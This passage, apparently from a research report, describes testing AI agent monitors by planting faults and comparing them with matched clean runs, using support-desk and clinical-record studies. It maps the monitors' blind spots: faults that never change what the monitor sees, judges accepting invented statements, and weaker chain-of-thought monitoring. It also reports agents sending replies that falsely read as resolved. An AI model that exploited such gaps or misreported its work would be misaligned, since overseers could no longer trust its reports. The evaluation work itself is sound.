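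Realigning the activations is not a reliable substitute. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the matrix A, so Shire and Kim tried two standard methods in 27 tests each. The false-alarm rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one method and in 13 tests with the other. A team that uses realignment to restore a probe's ranking should therefore remeasure the false-alarm rate afterwards.

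### Why planted faults need matched clean cases

To measure how many violations a monitor misses, a team needs to test it on known violations rather than harmless prompts. The team can create these violations by fault injection. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which software engineers put deliberate mistakes into a program to see whether their tests catch them. To test a monitor of AI agents, the team copies the record of a task that an agent carried out correctly and introduces one error into the copy. The monitor then assesses the original and the copy separately.

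The share of faulty copies that a monitor flags is misleading by itself, because a monitor that flags everything catches every fault. The solution is to subtract the share of originals that it flags:

Δ = (flagged faulty copies − flagged originals) / number of pairs

This score is called paired discrimination (Δ). If a monitor flags 60 of 100 faulty copies and 56 of the 100 originals, its Δ is only 0.04, so the faults account for very few of its flags. A monitor that flags the same 60 copies but only two originals has a Δ of 0.58.

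*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used this method on a simulated customer support desk. A script handled 100 requests correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the policy, checking eligibility, issuing a refund or passing the case on, and replying. A program then produced 300 faulty versions, 50 for each of six types of error. The monitors were two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

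| Monitor | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, request and final reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| 14B model, checking every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 8B model, checking every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The 8B model flagged 397 of the 400 runs and couldn't distinguish faulty ones from clean ones, yet it would rank best of the three if judged only by the share of faults it flagged.

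The first row shows why the clean cases must match the faulty ones. Subtracting the overall rates gives 0.28, but Δ is only 0.16. The monitor flagged 13 of 17 clean refunds at full price but none of 50 clean cases of certain other kinds, and the planted faults weren't spread evenly across the kinds of request. Comparing each fault with its own clean original removes this effect.

The 14B model that checked every step flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be correct.

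### Faults that never reach the monitor

Some faults don't change anything that the monitor receives. If an agent issues the right refund but skips the eligibility check, its reply to the customer can be exactly the same as if it had followed the procedure. Let V(x) be the part of a run x that the monitor receives, and let x′ be the faulty copy. If

V(x′) = V(x)

then a monitor whose verdict depends only on its input has the same probability of flagging both runs, so its expected Δ is zero. This is true of any such monitor, however capable. A better model or a better prompt can't help, and neither can a panel of monitors with the same input.

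Four of Mohammadi's six fault types left the reply unchanged. For all four, the monitor that received only the request and the reply had a Δ of zero. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, which could be mistaken for partial detection. In a rerun two months later with newer software, it flagged only 20% to 26% of them, and Δ was again zero. When the same model received every step and checked each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults.

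A monitor with access to the evidence may not use it. When the 14B model received every step but was told to judge only the reply, its Δ on the same faults was 0.69 instead of 1.00. The step-by-step monitor was also poor at checking replies. In 50 runs, the agent's reply contained an invented promise, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The monitor caught all eight replies that contained the same sentence, an apology offering a voucher, but only one of the other 42. In some of its mistaken verdicts, the monitor mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

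A monitor's input can also become less informative when developers change the model it watches. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is less dependable than it was for the previous model. It calls for auditing methods that examine more than this reasoning.

### Planted errors in medical records

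*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied the same method to agents that look up test results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. The study created 416 faulty runs by adding errors to 193 correct ones. There were eight types of error, such as choosing the wrong patient, multiplying a dose by ten or skipping a required laboratory test. Six open-weight language models then judged each run with different amounts of information. The table gives their average results when told to look for errors step by step.

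| Information given to the judge | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer did no better on faults that changed that answer. A wrong potassium level looks as plausible as the right one to a judge that can't consult the patient's record. Showing judges the record system's responses let them check the values, which raised Δ by 0.39 over all faults and by 0.64 for misreported values. Adding the agent's reasoning lowered detection of misreported values by 0.18. Even with all the information, misreported values were the hardest errors to catch, with a Δ of 0.45. In nine of 40 mistaken "safe" verdicts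 reviewed, the judge wrote in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record.

A judge's specialisation did not predict its reliability. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with extra medical training, had a lower Δ than the ordinary version. It missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. Combining all six judges raised Δ only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped.

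Adding a different kind of check helped more. The benchmark's own grader, which has the reference answers, passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory test. A program with fixed rules caught all 38, but it missed every wrong medical code. A majority of the judges caught all of the wrong codes but only 35% of the misreported values, while the program caught 70% of those values. Together, the program and the judges caught 97% of the planted faults, compared with 71% for the program alone and 87% for the judges. The program may look better here than it would in a hospital, because Ghafouri used only runs that had passed the program's rules as the correct originals, so the program could not raise a false alarm on any of them.

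The rules also found mistakes that nobody had planted. Of 587 unmodified runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted, nine broke a rule. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but hadn't looked up the test result that would justify the decision.

A judge that scores well on planted faults can still give mostly false warnings in use if faults are much rarer there. More than half of the runs in Ghafouri's test contained an error. If only 1% did, 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, and if 5% did, 63% would be. If one action in 10,000 were unsafe, as in the opening example, a judge with the same error rates would raise roughly 300 false alarms for each real violation it caught.

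### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

A monitor's score on planted faults applies to real faults only if the two are similar. Mohammadi checked this by having Qwen2.5-14B, instead of the script, handle 60 requests. A rule checker found faults in 13 of these runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-by-step monitor flagged six of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops.

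The planted versions were probably easier to recognise, because in them the agent stopped and sent the customer a holding message. In the seven real cases that the monitor missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped and sent a reply that read as if it had resolved the request. The fault injection program never produced that combination. Thirteen cases are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and the same model acted as both agent and monitor. But the comparison shows that faults of the same type can differ in how hard they are to catch.

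A planted fault can also leave clues that a real one would not. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the full price of an order, but its reply stated the smaller amount that the policy allowed, because the program had changed the refund but not the reply. A monitor could detect this mismatch without understanding the policy. In all 20 cases where the language model issued the refund itself, its reply matched the amount refunded.

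Ghafouri reduced this problem by updating the final answer whenever it mentioned a value that the planted error had changed. The study also included 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields of a request, to check that the judges weren't just reacting to signs of editing. These edits had little effect on the results. The runs still differ from real use in other ways. Each faulty run contains a single error, whereas one mistake by a real agent can lead to others. Nearly all the correct runs with medication orders came from scripts, because the agents rarely succeeded at such tasks.

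Missing a planted fault is therefore stronger evidence about a monitor than catching one. If a monitor fails to flag a planted tenfold overdose, it could miss real overdoses too. But a monitor that catches every planted early stop may still miss most of the real ones. A team can make its tests more realistic by collecting its own agents' failures and planting faults that imitate them. The seven misleading replies in Mohammadi's experiment would be good examples to start with.
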